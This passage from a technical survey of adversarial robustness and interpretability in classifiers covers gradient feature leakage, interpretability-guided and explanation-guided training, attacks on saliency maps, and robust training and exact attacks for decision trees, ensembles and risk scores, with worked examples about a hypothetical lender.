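Both standard and adversarially trained networks classified 99.99% of test images correctly, and blanking the irrelevant block changed almost none of their predictions. But the standard networks' gradients highlighted both blocks, while those of the adversarially trained networks highlighted only the digit. When Shah and colleagues put the digit at the top of every image, the standard networks' gradients also highlighted only the digit. They call the standard networks' fault "feature leakage" because the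 gradient map for one image also marks places where the digit appears in other images.

They analysed leakage with a simpler dataset. In one version, each input has ten features. One of the first five, chosen at random, equals the label, +1 or −1, and all the others are zero. A classifier that adds up the first five features gets every example right, but its gradient is 1 for all five, even though four of them are zero in any given example.

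An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.35 can lower each of those five features by 0.35. This takes 1.75 off the total and makes it negative. One robust alternative is to discard the part of each feature that lies between −0.35 and 0.35 and add up what remains:

| Classifier | Score on the example | Lowest score under attack | Gradient on the first five features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of the five features | 1 | −0.75 | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 |
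| Sum of what exceeds 0.35 | 0.65 | 0.30 | 0, 0, 1, 0, 0 |

The robust classifier has to ignore small values, so its gradient is zero wherever the signal is absent. Trained networks behaved the same way. Standard networks gave all five features equal weight, while those trained with a budget of 0.35 highlighted only the feature that carried the signal.

Shah and colleagues also proved that leakage can occur in an idealised network with one infinitely wide hidden layer. When noise is low, some maximum-margin classifier has a gradient that is the same size everywhere the signal could appear and zero elsewhere. If training converges, it leads to a maximum-margin classifier, but the theorem doesn't rule out other maximum-margin classifiers without leakage.

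A leaky gradient is correct as a measure of sensitivity, since raising the fourth feature would raise the sum. It is unfaithful only when read as a list of the features that produced this particular decision. Multiplying the gradient by the input would fix this in the ten-feature example, where the other features are zero, but not in BlockMNIST, where the irrelevant block isn't blank. Hardening makes the simple gradient suitable for both readings, which is the clearest evidence that hardening can improve an explanation's content as well as its appearance.

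### Training for interpretability first

If robustness makes gradients easier to interpret, making gradients interpretable might also make a network robust. Noack, Ahern and colleagues (2019), in *An Empirical Study on the Relation between Network Interpretability and Adversarial Robustness*, tested this by adding two terms to the training loss:

$$L - \lambda_d \cos(g, m) + \lambda_m \lVert g\rVert_2$$

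Here g is the gradient of the correct class's logit and m is a target saliency map. The first term rewards a gradient that points in the same direction as the target, and the second penalises large gradients. The best targets were SmoothGrad maps from an adversarially trained network, with the small values removed. The controls were the same maps with their pixels shuffled, and maps from a standard network.

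| Training on CIFAR10 | Clean accuracy | Under ℓ2 attack, ε = 80/255 | Under ℓ∞ attack, ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 95.0% | 11.8% | 0.0% |
| Matching a standard network's maps | 84.4% | 53.8% | 1.8% |
| Matching a robust network's maps, shuffled | 85.7% | 58.2% | 1.9% |
| Matching a robust network's maps | 85.7% | 63.7% | 14.3% |
| Adversarial training (ℓ2, ε = 80/255) | 90.3% | 75.1% | 25.4% |

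The shuffled maps make no sense to a person, yet they produced about nine tenths of the improvement under the ℓ2 attack. That part presumably comes from the penalty on large gradients. The maps' content mattered more under the ℓ∞ attack, where the intact maps gave 14.3% and the shuffled ones 1.9%.

But the successful maps came from a robust network, so they may have worked by showing the new network which features are robust. Noack and colleagues argue that their method does more than copy the robust network. SmoothGrad maps mostly worked better than that network's plain gradients, and in one MNIST test the new network's accuracy under attack was 41%, compared with 32% for the robust network. Still, the standard network's SmoothGrad maps gave no more protection than shuffled ones. The experiment is better evidence that a robust network's maps contain useful information than that readable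 explanations make a network robust. Noack and colleagues don't offer the method as a practical defence, since it needs an adversarially trained network to begin with.

A network can be readable and have no robustness. In *Towards White Box Deep Learning*, Satkiewicz (2024) built a network of about 5,000 parameters to distinguish handwritten 3s from 5s. Its core is a set of eight learned stroke shapes, which the network can shift, turn or stretch slightly to fit an image. The last layer favours "3" if at least one of four shapes fits well and the other four fit badly, and applies the reverse rule for "5". A person can look at the shapes and see what the network is matching. But this design had a robust accuracy of 0% under an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3 when applied directly to the pixels.

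Satkiewicz traced the weakness to how the shapes respond to brightness, and added two layers in front of them. One turns each pixel into roughly "off", "undecided" or "on", which raised robust accuracy to about 86%. The other checks whether the pixel lies on a bright line, and raised it to about 92% under AutoAttack. Clean accuracy was about 99.5%. The complete network is still readable and needed no adversarial training, but it did need random noise in its training images. Without that noise, robust accuracy was about 62 percentage points lower.

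Here, readability helped the designer find and repair a weakness but did not prevent it. The repair resembles Nakkiran's trick of rounding features before adding them, and it suits MNIST because most pixels in a scanned digit are close to black or white. Colour photographs have no such natural threshold. A version for all ten digits had a robust accuracy of about 80%, and Satkiewicz expects harder datasets to need careful engineering.

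### Explanation-guided adversarial training

Adversarial training requires steady predictions, but a network can make steady predictions from the wrong part of a picture. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation-Guided Adversarial Training for Robust and Interpretable Models*, try to control both at once. Their training loss adds three terms to the ordinary classification loss:

- An adversarial term penalises differences between the clean image and its PGD-attacked version, both in the predicted probabilities and in the Grad-CAM heatmap.
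- A guidance term penalises differences between the heatmap and a guide to where the network should look.
- A regularising term blends pairs of training images from the same class, asks the blend's heatmap to match the blended heatmaps, and favours small heatmaps.

Ideally, the guide would be a person's marking of the object. To avoid that expense, Chen and colleagues use a greyscale copy of the image, reasoning that contrast tends to show where objects are. The substitute is crude, since for a black dog on snow it would direct the network to the snow. When they replaced the greyscale copies with human markings, accuracy on new kinds of photograph rose, in one case from 46.6% to 56.8%.

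They tested the method on eight photo datasets, four of them from wildlife cameras, using a 50-layer network and an ℓ∞-style limit of 0.02 on pixel changes. On one dataset, the method's robust accuracy was 55.7%, while none of the seven other methods exceeded 7.3%. Training took about 16% longer. They measured explanations by comprehensiveness, the drop in the class's probability when the highlighted region is removed, which should be high, and by sufficiency, the drop when only that region remains, which should be low.

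Their experiments without the guidance term show how much of this comes from guiding the explanations. Averaged over the eight datasets, their figures are:

| Training | Robust accuracy | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 13.1% | 32.6 | 25.1 |
| Full method without guidance | 58.1% | 37.4 | 28.2 |
| Full method | 56.5% | 42.0 | 34.3 |

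The adversarial part accounts for essentially all of the robustness. Guidance improved average comprehensiveness, but almost all of that gain came from two of the wildlife cameras. Of the eight datasets, comprehensiveness fell on four and sufficiency worsened on six. Both scores also measure drops in probability, so they share a problem with Deletion and Insertion. A network whose confidence drops sharply whenever part of an image is blanked will do well on comprehensiveness and badly on sufficiency, whatever its heatmap looks like, and the averages fit that pattern. The results therefore strongly support the claim of robustness but give only mixed support to the claim of better explanations.

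### Attacks on the explanation itself

An attacker may want to change a model's explanation without changing its prediction, for example to hide that the model relies on something improper. Chen and colleagues describe how Ghorbani and others did this to image classifiers in 2017. Their changes to the images were too small to see and did not alter the predicted class, but they drastically distorted the saliency map. Slack and others later fooled explanation methods that treat the model as a black box into highlighting features the attacker chose.

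The objective of adversarial training contains only the classification loss, so it does not protect the map directly. It may do so indirectly by reducing curvature. With H again the matrix of second derivatives, a small change δ alters the gradient by about

$$\nabla f(x+\delta) - \nabla f(x) \approx H\delta$$

If a feature has a slope of 1 and a curvature of 10, an attacker who can change the feature's value by 0.2 can move the slope anywhere from −1 to 3, which can reverse the explanation's sign. With a curvature of 1, the slope stays between 0.8 and 1.2. Adversarially trained networks tend to have lower curvature, so their gradient maps should be harder to distort. But their gradients are also smaller, so a small absolute change can still alter the ranking of pixels.

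Direct evidence is scarce. Chen and colleagues show heatmaps for three photographs before and after a PGD attack. Their own network's heatmap stayed on the dog, while those of a standard network and two others scattered or drifted to the background. But PGD attacks the prediction, and a heatmap should change when the prediction does. The comparison also omits a network with ordinary adversarial training. A proper test would hold the predicted class fixed and attack the heatmaps of a standard network and an adversarially trained one within the same perturbation budget. It would also check that the heatmaps are faithful, because a heatmap that always marks the centre of the picture would withstand any attack without explaining the prediction.

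## Decision trees under attack, and what hardening does to them

A small decision tree is its own explanation, so nobody needs to test whether that explanation is faithful. According to the fragility hypothesis, however, such a tree may be too easy to attack, and hardening it may make it too large to read.

### One path through a three-split tree

Suppose the hypothetical lender replaces its points system with a tree of three splits:

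1. Are the applicant's savings at least $5,000?
2. If they are, approve anyone with fewer than five credit cards and refuse the rest.
3. If they are not, approve anyone with at least three years in their job and refuse the rest.

An applicant has $4,800 in savings, two cards and one year in her job. She falls short at the first split and again at the job split, so the lender refuses her. If she borrows $200 for a day, she goes down the other branch and her two cards get her approved. In the points system, $200 added 0.4 of a point and could only help someone within 0.4 of the pass mark. In the tree, a change in savings matters only if it crosses the threshold, so one dollar can reverse a decision and thousands of dollars may have no effect. The tree's robust accuracy therefore depends on how many people are close to the thresholds that decide their cases.

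An applicant who has read the tree knows that she needs exactly $200. Without the tree, she could find the threshold by trial and error. If savings range from $0 to $50,000, nine applications would locate it to within $100, since each one halves the remaining range.

For a single tree, an attacker can work out the smallest successful change by hand. Each leaf, or ending, accepts a range of values for each feature, so the attacker goes through the leaves with the desired outcome and adds up what it would take to reach each one. Suppose the applicant has five cards instead of two, and the lender rescales savings from $0–50,000, cards from 0–20 and years in the job from 0–20 so that each runs from 0 to 1:

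| Way to be approved | Changes needed | ℓ0 | ℓ1 | ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enough savings, few cards | $200 more and one card fewer | 2 | 0.054 | 0.05 |
| Low savings, long in the job | Two more years | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The ℓ1 size is the sum of the changes. An attacker who wants to alter as few facts as possible will find it easier to change the job, while one who wants every alteration to be small will find it easier to change savings and cards.

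PGD would find neither route, because a tree's output is flat except at its thresholds, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. The zero gradient protects the tree no more than it protected the saturated lender's model. In *Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2019) remark that it might lead people to think trees are more robust than neural networks, and they successfully attack trees with a method that needs only the model's outputs.

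### Exact attacks on boosted trees and forests

Many tree models in practical use are ensembles. A boosted model adds up the outputs of small trees, each of which corrects errors left by the earlier ones. A random forest combines the predictions of many trees, often deep ones, each grown with some randomness. The smallest input change that fools the model is much harder to find in an ensemble than in a single tree, because a change that helps the attacker in one tree may work against the attacker in another.

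Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2015), in *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, proved that the problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case quickly. They nevertheless solved it exactly for ensembles of realistic size by writing it as an integer program, a set of linear conditions on variables that are mostly 0 or 1. For the lender's tree and the applicant with five cards, the program under ℓ0 is

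$$\begin{aligned}\text{minimize}\quad &(1-s)+(1-j)+c\\ \text{subject to}\quad &u_1+u_2=s,\qquad u_3+u_4=1-s\\ &u_1\le j\le 1-u_2,\qquad u_3\le c\le 1-u_4\\ &-u_1+u_2+u_3-u_4\ge 0\end{aligned}$$

The variable s equals 1 if the applicant has savings below $5,000, j equals 1 if they have held their job for under three years, and c equals 1 if they have fewer than five cards. These variables start at 1, 1 and 0, and the first line counts how many change. Each u equals 1 if the applicant ends in the corresponding leaf. The middle lines keep the leaf consistent with the splits, and the last line requires an approving leaf (u₂ or u₃). The solution changes only j.

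For an ensemble, each tree has its own leaf variables, but all the trees share s, j and c, and the last line sums their outputs. Further conditions can rule out impossible inputs, such as an applicant with two marital statuses. The solution is also an exact counterfactual explanation.

Kantchelian and colleagues attacked seven models that distinguish handwritten 2s from 6s, using 100 test images that all seven classified correctly. The boosted trees (1,000 trees of depth 4) misclassified 0.25% of the test set and the random forest (80 trees of depth up to 22) 0.20%, among the lowest error rates of the seven. Yet these two models could be fooled with the smallest changes under all four norms. In an early version of the study, the median attack on the boosted trees changed 8 of the 784 pixels. Chen and colleagues later trained a boosted model with the same settings and found that the smallest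 ℓ∞ change needed to fool it averaged 0.064, or about 16 of the 255 steps between black and white.

A support vector machine, which compares each image with stored training examples, appeared hardest to attack. But Kantchelian and colleagues had no exact attack for it or for the neural network they tested, so both may be weaker than they appeared. They did have exact attacks for the trees and the linear models, and the trees were again easier to attack.

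An ℓ1 penalty makes a linear model simpler by leaving few nonzero weights, but the model trained with one was much easier to attack than the model trained with an ℓ2 penalty. Kantchelian and colleagues attribute this to the large weights that sparsity concentrates on a few pixels. Large weights matter most when the attack is limited in ℓ1 norm, because the attacker can then put the whole perturbation ε on one feature and lower the score by ε times the largest weight. Sparse weights helped against the ℓ∞ attacker in the earlier calculation, so whether sparsity makes a model fragile depends on the norm.

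### Adversarial boosting

Kantchelian and colleagues also hardened the boosted trees. Before adding each new tree, they altered up to 28 pixels in every training image to make the current ensemble as wrong as possible, then trained the new tree on the original and altered images together. Over 1,000 rounds, training used more than 11 million altered images.

They had to raise the maximum depth from 4 to 6 to get an acceptable error rate. A tree of depth 4 has at most 16 leaves and one of depth 6 has at most 64, so the limit for the ensemble rose from 16,000 leaves to 64,000. The error rate fell from 0.25% to 0.20%, a difference of one image in a test set of 1,990.

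The hardened ensemble resisted ℓ0 attacks better than any other model in the comparison. In the early version, which used a different retraining procedure, the median number of pixels an attack had to change rose from 8 to 30. But the hardened ensemble was easier to attack than the original under ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞. Chen and colleagues suggest that adversarial boosting may have failed under these norms because the trees from the first few rounds, grown when there were few trees to attack, remain in the final model and weaken it.

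The added depth made little difference to readability, since nobody could have read the original ensemble either. But it did make exact counterfactual explanations harder to compute. The solver had found the exact smallest changes for the original model, but it was still running after a day on the hardened one. Kantchelian and colleagues therefore reported the best attack it found in an hour, so the true smallest change may be smaller.

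### How one flip defeats a rule list

Ensembles may be fragile for reasons unrelated to readability. A theorem in *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Hsu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) bears more directly on readable models. It concerns rule lists, which are trees with a single long branch. The model checks the rules in order and uses the first one whose condition holds to make its prediction.

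All features and labels are 0 or 1. Each rule predicts the majority label of the training examples it captures, and the first rule predicts 0. Let I be the position of the first rule that predicts 1, and let l be the largest number of features in any one condition. An attacker may flip up to l + I − 1 features in each example, or just one if every condition uses a single feature. Then

$$\text{error under attack}-\text{ordinary error}\ \ge\ \frac{n_+-\bar n_+}{n}$$

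where n is the number of examples, n₊ the number with label 1, and n̄₊ the number of those that the rules before rule I capture.

The proof shows that every example that reaches rule I can be attacked. If its label is 1, the attacker makes the first rule's condition true, and the model outputs 0. If its label is 0, the attacker makes rule I apply, using the extra I − 1 flips to keep the earlier rules from applying first, and the model outputs 1.

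Suppose the lender has 1,000 past applicants and labels those who repaid 1. Its rule list refuses anyone with an unpaid court judgment, then approves anyone with savings of $5,000 or more, then refuses everyone else:

| Rule | Repaid | Defaulted | Errors | Errors after one flip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Court judgment: refuse | 50 | 150 | 50 | at least 50 |
| Savings: approve | 480 | 70 | 70 | 550 |
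| Everyone else: refuse | 70 | 180 | 70 | 250 |
| Total | 600 | 400 | 190 | at least 850 |

The theorem guarantees a rise of at least (600 − 50)/1,000, or 55 percentage points. The actual rise, from 19% to at least 85%, is at least 66 points.

This is less serious than it looks, because 48 of the 66 points come from good applicants to whose records the attacker adds a court judgment. No applicant would do that to herself, although a malicious rival or a clerical error might. The other 18 points come from people who would default and pretend to have savings. A flip is also a large change in data like these. The theorem treats acquiring a court judgment as the same size as any other single change and assumes that neither alters the correct label.

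The bound does not depend on the number of rules. If every condition uses one feature, a list of fifty rules is as vulnerable to a single flip as a list of three, so the theorem gives no reason to expect a longer list to be safer. Hsu and colleagues instead suggest keeping several near-optimal models and switching among them.

### Scoring a split by its worst case

Ordinary algorithms build a decision tree from the top down. At each node, they try every feature and threshold and keep the split that best separates the classes. A common way to score a split is by how much it lowers the average Gini impurity. A group's Gini impurity is 2p(1 − p), where p is the share of one class in the group, so it is 0 for a pure group and 0.5 for an even mixture.

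Chen and colleagues changed only the scoring:

1. Find the examples within ε of the threshold. An attacker can push these to either side, while all the others stay where they are. Each split uses one feature, so changes to the other features do not matter.
2. Place the examples near the threshold in whatever way gives the split its lowest score.
3. Choose the feature and threshold whose lowest score is highest.

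For example, the lender has five past applicants who repaid and five who defaulted. Savings separate them perfectly, but three from each group are within $500 of the threshold, the most that an attacker could change. The number of cards separates them less well, but nobody is near that threshold:

| | Split on savings | Split on cards |
|---|---|---|
| Below the threshold | 5 defaulted | 1 defaulted, 4 repaid |
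| Above the threshold | 5 repaid | 4 defaulted, 1 repaid |
| Ordinary score | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| Worst-case score | 0 | 0.18 |
| Accuracy | 100% | 80% |
| Accuracy under attack | 40% | 80% |

The attacker's best placement leaves two of each group below the savings threshold and three of each above, so knowing which side a borrower is on doesn't help predict their group. Ordinary training splits on savings, while robust training splits on cards. Both trees have one split, so hardening has changed the explanation without lengthening it, unlike in the three-point example, where the robust tree needed a second split. But the hardened tree no longer uses savings, the better predictor, so someone who reads it to find out what distinguishes reliable borrowers will learn less.

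Step 2 takes the most computation, since 30 examples near a threshold allow about a billion placements. For single trees, Chen and colleagues look for the placement that comes closest to dividing both classes between the two sides in the same proportions. For boosted trees, they try only four placements: leave the examples alone, move them all to one side, move them all to the other, or swap the sides. For the savings split, these would score 0.50, 0.125, 0.125 and 0.02. The lowest score is slightly above the true worst case of 0, so the shortcut can overrate a split, though here it still leads to the right choice.

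### Measured sizes of hardened trees

Chen and colleagues measured robustness as the smallest ℓ∞ change that altered a correct decision, averaged over test examples. Every feature ranged from 0 to 1. The figures below were computed with the exact attack of Kantchelian and colleagues. In each pair, the first figure is for the ordinary model and the second is for the hardened one.

| Data and model | Depth | Clean accuracy | Average smallest attack |
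|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer, one tree | 5, 5 | 94.2%, 94.8% | 0.173, 0.463 |
| Diabetes, one tree | 5, 5 | 74.7%, 68.8% | 0.060, 0.203 |
| Radar signals (ionosphere), one tree | 4, 4 | 92.9%, 98.6% | 0.096, 0.358 |
| Breast cancer, 4 boosted trees | 6, 8 | 96.4%, 97.8% | 0.201, 0.406 |
| Diabetes, 20 boosted trees | 5, 5 | 77.3%, 78.6% | 0.047, 0.114 |
| RNA sequences (cod-rna), 80 boosted trees | 4, 5 | 96.5%, 88.0% | 0.034, 0.054 |
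| Digits 2 and 6, 1,000 boosted trees | 4, 6 | 99.8%, 99.7% | 0.064, 0.315 |

The single trees became roughly three to four times harder to attack without getting deeper. Depth is only a rough guide to size, since a tree of depth 5 can have anywhere from 6 to 32 leaves. The effect on accuracy varied, and the test sets were small. Hardening led to four more correct classifications out of 70 on the radar data and nine fewer out of 154 on the diabetes data. Chen and colleagues suggest that accuracy sometimes rose because a threshold with few examples near it is also less sensitive to random noise in the training data.

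They also hardened boosted trees on 11 datasets, keeping the number of trees the same as in the ordinary model. The hardened trees were deeper on three datasets and equally deep on the other eight. Accuracy fell on seven datasets. On the RNA data, it fell by 8.5 percentage points even though the hardened trees were one level deeper.

These figures do not show that readable trees are easier to attack than ensembles. Fooling the single ordinary tree took slightly larger input changes than fooling the ordinary ensemble on the diabetes data, and slightly smaller ones on the breast cancer data. After hardening, the single tree was more resistant than the ensemble on both datasets. The ensembles were more accurate, by nearly 10 points on the diabetes data after hardening.

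### Faster and optimal robust trees

TREANT, a later method, lets users describe an attacker with rules for how each feature can change, but it is slow because it solves an optimization problem for every split. Vos and Verwer introduced GROOT in *Efficient Training of Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples* (2020). GROOT computes the worst-case Gini impurity efficiently and was about a hundred times faster than TREANT, with competitive robust accuracy.

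In GROOT, the user sets a separate limit for each feature. The lender could allow $500 either way on savings, one card either way and no change to age, so dollars and cards don't need a common unit. Another setting, ρ, controls the balance between accuracy for ordinary users and robustness against attackers.

All these methods are greedy, meaning they fix each split before considering the ones below it. But the best robust tree may include a split that looks poor on its own. In *Robust Optimal Classification Trees Against Adversarial Examples* (2021), Vos and Verwer searched for optimal trees, using GROOT and TREANT as the greedy baselines.

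*Towards Robust Interpretable Surrogates for Optimization* (Goerigk, Hartisch and Merten, 2024) describes an exact search for a related problem. Each tree outputs a route instead of a class, and an adversary distorts its input travel costs. One program finds the best tree of limited depth against a list of distortions, and another finds the worst distortion for that tree and adds it to the list. The two alternate until the second program finds no distortion worse than those already on the list.

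In their example, there are two routes of two roads each and five days of past costs. The ordinary tree has one split, on whether the first road costs at most 5. It picks the cheaper route every day, for a total of 36, but an adversary who can distort the costs by 5 units in all can raise the total to 50. Adding a second split on the same branch, on whether the second road costs at most 6.5, keeps the ordinary total at 36 and lowers the worst case to 43 (Goerigk and colleagues give 41, but the costs they list add up to 43).

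### Certified boosted stumps

In 2019, Andriushchenko and Hein developed a boosting method for ensembles of stumps, which are trees with a single split. The resulting ensembles come with a proof of robustness, which is feasible because each stump uses only one feature. Under an ℓ∞ budget, the attacker's choice for one feature does not limit the choice for another, so one can find the worst value of each feature separately and add up the results.

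Suppose a lender's score starts at −1, gains 2 if the applicant has at least $5,000 in savings and loses 3 if the applicant has five or more cards. The lender approves scores above zero, and an attacker can change savings by up to $500 and the number of cards by one. An applicant with $6,000 and three cards scores 1. At worst she has $5,500 and four cards, which still scores 1, so her approval is certified. Another applicant with $5,200 and three cards also scores 1, but his approval can't be certified because he would score −1 with $4,700. In deeper trees, the effect of one feature can depend on another, so finding the worst change to each feature separately no longer gives the exact worst case.

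The same property makes the ensemble readable in a way that other ensembles are not. All the stumps that use savings add up to one step graph, as do all those that use cards. Five hundred stumps on 20 features therefore reduce to 20 graphs. The resulting model is longer than the points system but of the same kind.

### A 2025 comparison

*On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees* (Gerlach, Anastacio and Hoos, 2025) compares eight kinds of tree ensemble on six datasets. It tunes every method for both clean and robust accuracy and computes robust accuracy exactly with an integer program. The table gives median clean accuracy followed by robust accuracy. "Robust forest" is a random forest that uses the fast version of Chen and colleagues' worst-case scoring.

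| Data | Ordinary forest | GROOT forest | Robust forest | Certified stumps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wine | 97%, 86% | 97%, 86% | 95%, 88% | 94%, 83% |
| Radar signals | 92%, 83% | 94%, 92% | 94%, 88% | 92%, 90% |
| German credit | 73%, 70% | 70%, 69% | 74%, 71% | 73%, 72% |
| Income (Adult) | 85%, 84% | 85%, 84% | 85%, 85% | 85%, 85% |
| Malware | 58%, 41% | 59%, 58% | 60%, 57% | 60%, 60% |
| Payment fraud | 77%, 10% | 77%, 76% | 76%, 73% | 78%, 78% |

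Hardening made a large difference on the malware and fraud data but little difference on the wine, credit and income data, where the ordinary forest was already fairly robust. It rarely reduced clean accuracy by more than a point or two.

The fraud result shows how fragile thresholds can be. An attack budget of only 0.00015 was enough to make the ordinary forest misclassify most records. Gerlach and colleagues had chosen each budget so that an ordinary forest would lose about a tenth of its accuracy. This one lost far more, so the size of the drop evidently depends on the forest's tuning.

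The credit figures need a different caution because the German data contain 700 good risks and 300 bad ones. A model that approves everyone therefore has clean and robust accuracy of about 70%. Gerlach and colleagues warn that a model can gain robustness simply by favouring the larger class. A tree hardened in this way might be left with almost no splits, making its explanation easy to read but useless to an applicant.

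The certified stump ensembles, which reduce to one graph per feature, had the highest robust accuracy, or tied for it, on the last four datasets in the table. But they were slower to train, taking 47 minutes on the fraud data, compared with 2.5 seconds for a GROOT forest.

Gerlach and colleagues also varied the size of ordinary forests, from 5 trees of depth 3 (at most 40 leaves) to 125 trees of depth 9 (at most 64,000). On the credit, income and fraud data, smaller perturbations tended to be enough to change the predictions of forests with deeper trees, while the radar data showed no clear pattern. Beyond a certain point, adding trees made little difference to robustness. The time needed for an exact check of a forest grew steeply with both depth and the number of trees. The result on depth may not carry over from ordinary forests to a single hardened tree, but it suggests that a lender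 who keeps trees shallow so staff can read them may also be making them harder to attack.

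## When a small model can also be robust

The arrangement of the data largely determines whether a model small enough to read can also be accurate and robust. In *Connecting Interpretability and Robustness in Decision Trees through Separation*, Moshkovitz, Yang and Chaudhuri (2021) examined two assumptions about the data. Under the weaker assumption, a robust classifier is guaranteed to exist, but the smallest accurate tree can be enormous. The stricter assumption guarantees a short model that is also robust.

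### Separated data and the size of a tree

The weaker assumption is r-separation. A dataset has this property if every positive example x and every negative example x′ satisfy

$$\lVert x-x'\rVert_\infty \ge 2r$$

An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget below r then cannot move two examples of opposite classes to the same point, so some classifier gets every example right under attack. The three points used earlier, (−1, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 0.3), have r = 0.5, the budget at which robust classification became impossible.

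If all d features lie between −1 and 1, r-separated data always have a tree that makes no training errors and is at most 6d/r splits deep. The proof lays a grid over the data:

1. Choose a spacing of at least r but less than 2r, and place thresholds at that spacing along every feature. At most 6/r thresholds per feature are enough.
2. Take any positive and any negative example. They differ by at least 2r in some feature, which is more than the spacing, so a threshold lies between them.
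3. Build a tree that asks about every threshold of every feature. Examples of opposite classes never reach the same leaf.

With a grid spacing of r, no cell comes within r/2 of both classes, so some labeling of the cells makes the tree robust to any perturbation smaller than r/2.

The depth limit does not depend on the number of examples, but it can be far too large. For the three points, the limit is 24, although two splits are enough. For 20 features and r = 0.5, the limit is 240, and even a tree 20 splits deep can have a million leaves.

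The features also need a limited range. Moshkovitz and colleagues describe a long diagonal row of tight clusters, each with two positive points just above the diagonal and two negative points just below it. One slanted line separates the classes, but a tree can only cut parallel to the axes. Each cut leaves almost every cluster whole, so a tree of any given size does little better than guessing if the row is long enough. Shrinking the row to fit between −1 and 1 would make r tiny.

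Even the best possible separation does not guarantee a small tree. Suppose every feature is −1 or 1, the data contain all 2ᵈ combinations, and the label is parity, so an example is positive if its number of 1s is odd. Any two examples differ by 2 in some feature, so r = 1, the largest value possible in this range. But knowing only some of the features gives no information about parity. With d = 3, for example, fixing the first two values leaves one positive and one negative example. A tree therefore gains accuracy only from leaves that hold a single example, and Moshkovitz and colleagues show that an accuracy of 0.5 + a requires a tree of size at least a × 2ᵈ. With 20 features, 60% accuracy requires a tree of size more than 100,000.

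Parity nevertheless has a robust classifier that is easy to describe. It rounds each feature to −1 or 1 and checks whether the number of 1s is odd, which gets every example right under any ℓ∞ budget below 1. A tree with no robustness has to be just as large as a robust one, so robustness doesn't explain the tree's size. In Nakkiran's construction, by contrast, the hard function became necessary only when an attacker erased an easier feature. Parity therefore doesn't support the complexity hypothesis. It is a poor fit for decision trees because they test one feature at a time.

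### A margin makes one feature informative

The stricter assumption is that a linear classifier separates the data with a margin γ. This means that there are weights w, whose absolute values add up to 1, such that every example x with label y (+1 or −1) satisfies

$$y\,(w\cdot x)\ge\gamma$$

Data with this margin are also γ-separated. The weighted sums of a positive and a negative example differ by at least 2γ, and a weighted average of differences can't exceed the largest one, so some feature must differ by at least 2γ.

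The linear classifier is already robust, because an attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of ε can lower its margin by at most ε. But it may have a different fractional weight for each of several hundred features. The remaining step is to show that a model short enough to read can do nearly as well.

The proof depends on a single feature always being informative. Suppose every feature is −1 or 1, and flip the signs of features where necessary so that no weight is negative:

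1. In any one example, let p be the total weight of the features that match the label. The margin is p − (1 − p), which is at least γ, so p is at least (1 + γ)/2.
2. This holds for every example, so the weighted average of the features' accuracies over the whole dataset is also at least (1 + γ)/2.
3. At least one feature must be as accurate as the average.

For example, suppose the label is the majority vote of three features. Giving each feature a weight of ⅓ produces a margin of ⅓, so some feature must match the label at least two thirds of the time. If the data leave out the two unanimous cases, each feature matches the label in exactly four of the remaining six.

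The argument holds for any weighting of the examples. It also extends to numerical features, where the informative rule has the form "feature i is at least θ". Parity has no linear margin because each of its features matches the label exactly half the time.

Moshkovitz and colleagues point out that a feature can predict the label perfectly and have zero weight in w, while a feature with the same value in every example can have a large weight. Anyone who ranks the usefulness of features by their weights in a linear classifier can therefore be badly misled.

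CART, a standard method for growing trees, can use the informative features. Under the margin assumption, the tree size it needs for a given error rate depends on γ but not on the number of features or examples. However, the tree can still be as fragile at its thresholds as the lender's tree.

### From single features to a robust risk score

Moshkovitz and colleagues therefore use a risk score, which adds a small whole number of points for each condition that holds and compares the total with a pass mark. Crossing one threshold changes the total only by the points for that condition. Their algorithm, BBM-RS, builds the score from informative features with Boost-by-Majority, a method that Freund published in 1995:

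1. Lower every feature of each positive training example by a small amount τ, and raise every feature of each negative one by τ.
2. Find the condition "feature i is at least θ" that best predicts the labels, and add it to the score.
3. Change the importance of the examples as Boost-by-Majority prescribes, and find the best condition for the new weighting.
4. Stop after T rounds, and predict "positive" if at least half of the chosen conditions hold.

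The number of conditions needed is

$$T = O\!\left(\frac{1}{\gamma^{2}}\,\log\frac{1}{\text{error}}\right)$$

which again does not depend on the number of features. Each round adds one equally weighted condition, so a condition chosen twice gets double points. More common boosting methods would give the conditions fractional weights.

The shift in step 1 makes the score robust. Every condition has the form "at least" and adds points, so raising a feature can never lower the total. The best attack on a positive example is therefore to lower every feature by the whole budget, as the shift does. If the score classifies the shifted copy correctly, it also correctly classifies any other input within τ of the original, because that input's features are at least as high as the copy's. The same reasoning applies in reverse to negative examples. The shift is the worst case for every score of this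 form, so training doesn't require repeated attacks.

With τ = γ/2, the shift also reduces the margin to γ/2, and the guarantee covers changes of up to γ/2. Halving γ in the formula quadruples the number of conditions, so making the score provably robust can make it up to about four times as long.

One of their scores predicts whether a bank's client will open an account after a marketing call. It predicts that the client will if the total is above zero. The two clients here are invented:

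| Condition | Points | First client | Second client |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting score | −7 | −7 | −7 |
| Aged 75 or over | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Called in the first quarter | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Called before | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Previous call was successful | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Employment variation rate below −1 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | 1 | −1 |
| Prediction | | Opens an account | Does not |

An earlier algorithm for risk scores, LCPA, produced a score with nine conditions for the same data.

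The two clients differ in one fact and get opposite predictions, even though the model is robust, because every feature in this dataset is a flag with the value 0 or 1. The score puts its threshold halfway between those values, so it ignores any change smaller than 0.5. But a client's flag can only change by a full 1, as the age flag does when the client turns 75. Converting ages into flags before training moved the fragile age threshold out of the model, so an ℓ∞ measurement on the flags no longer detects it.

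### Thirteen datasets

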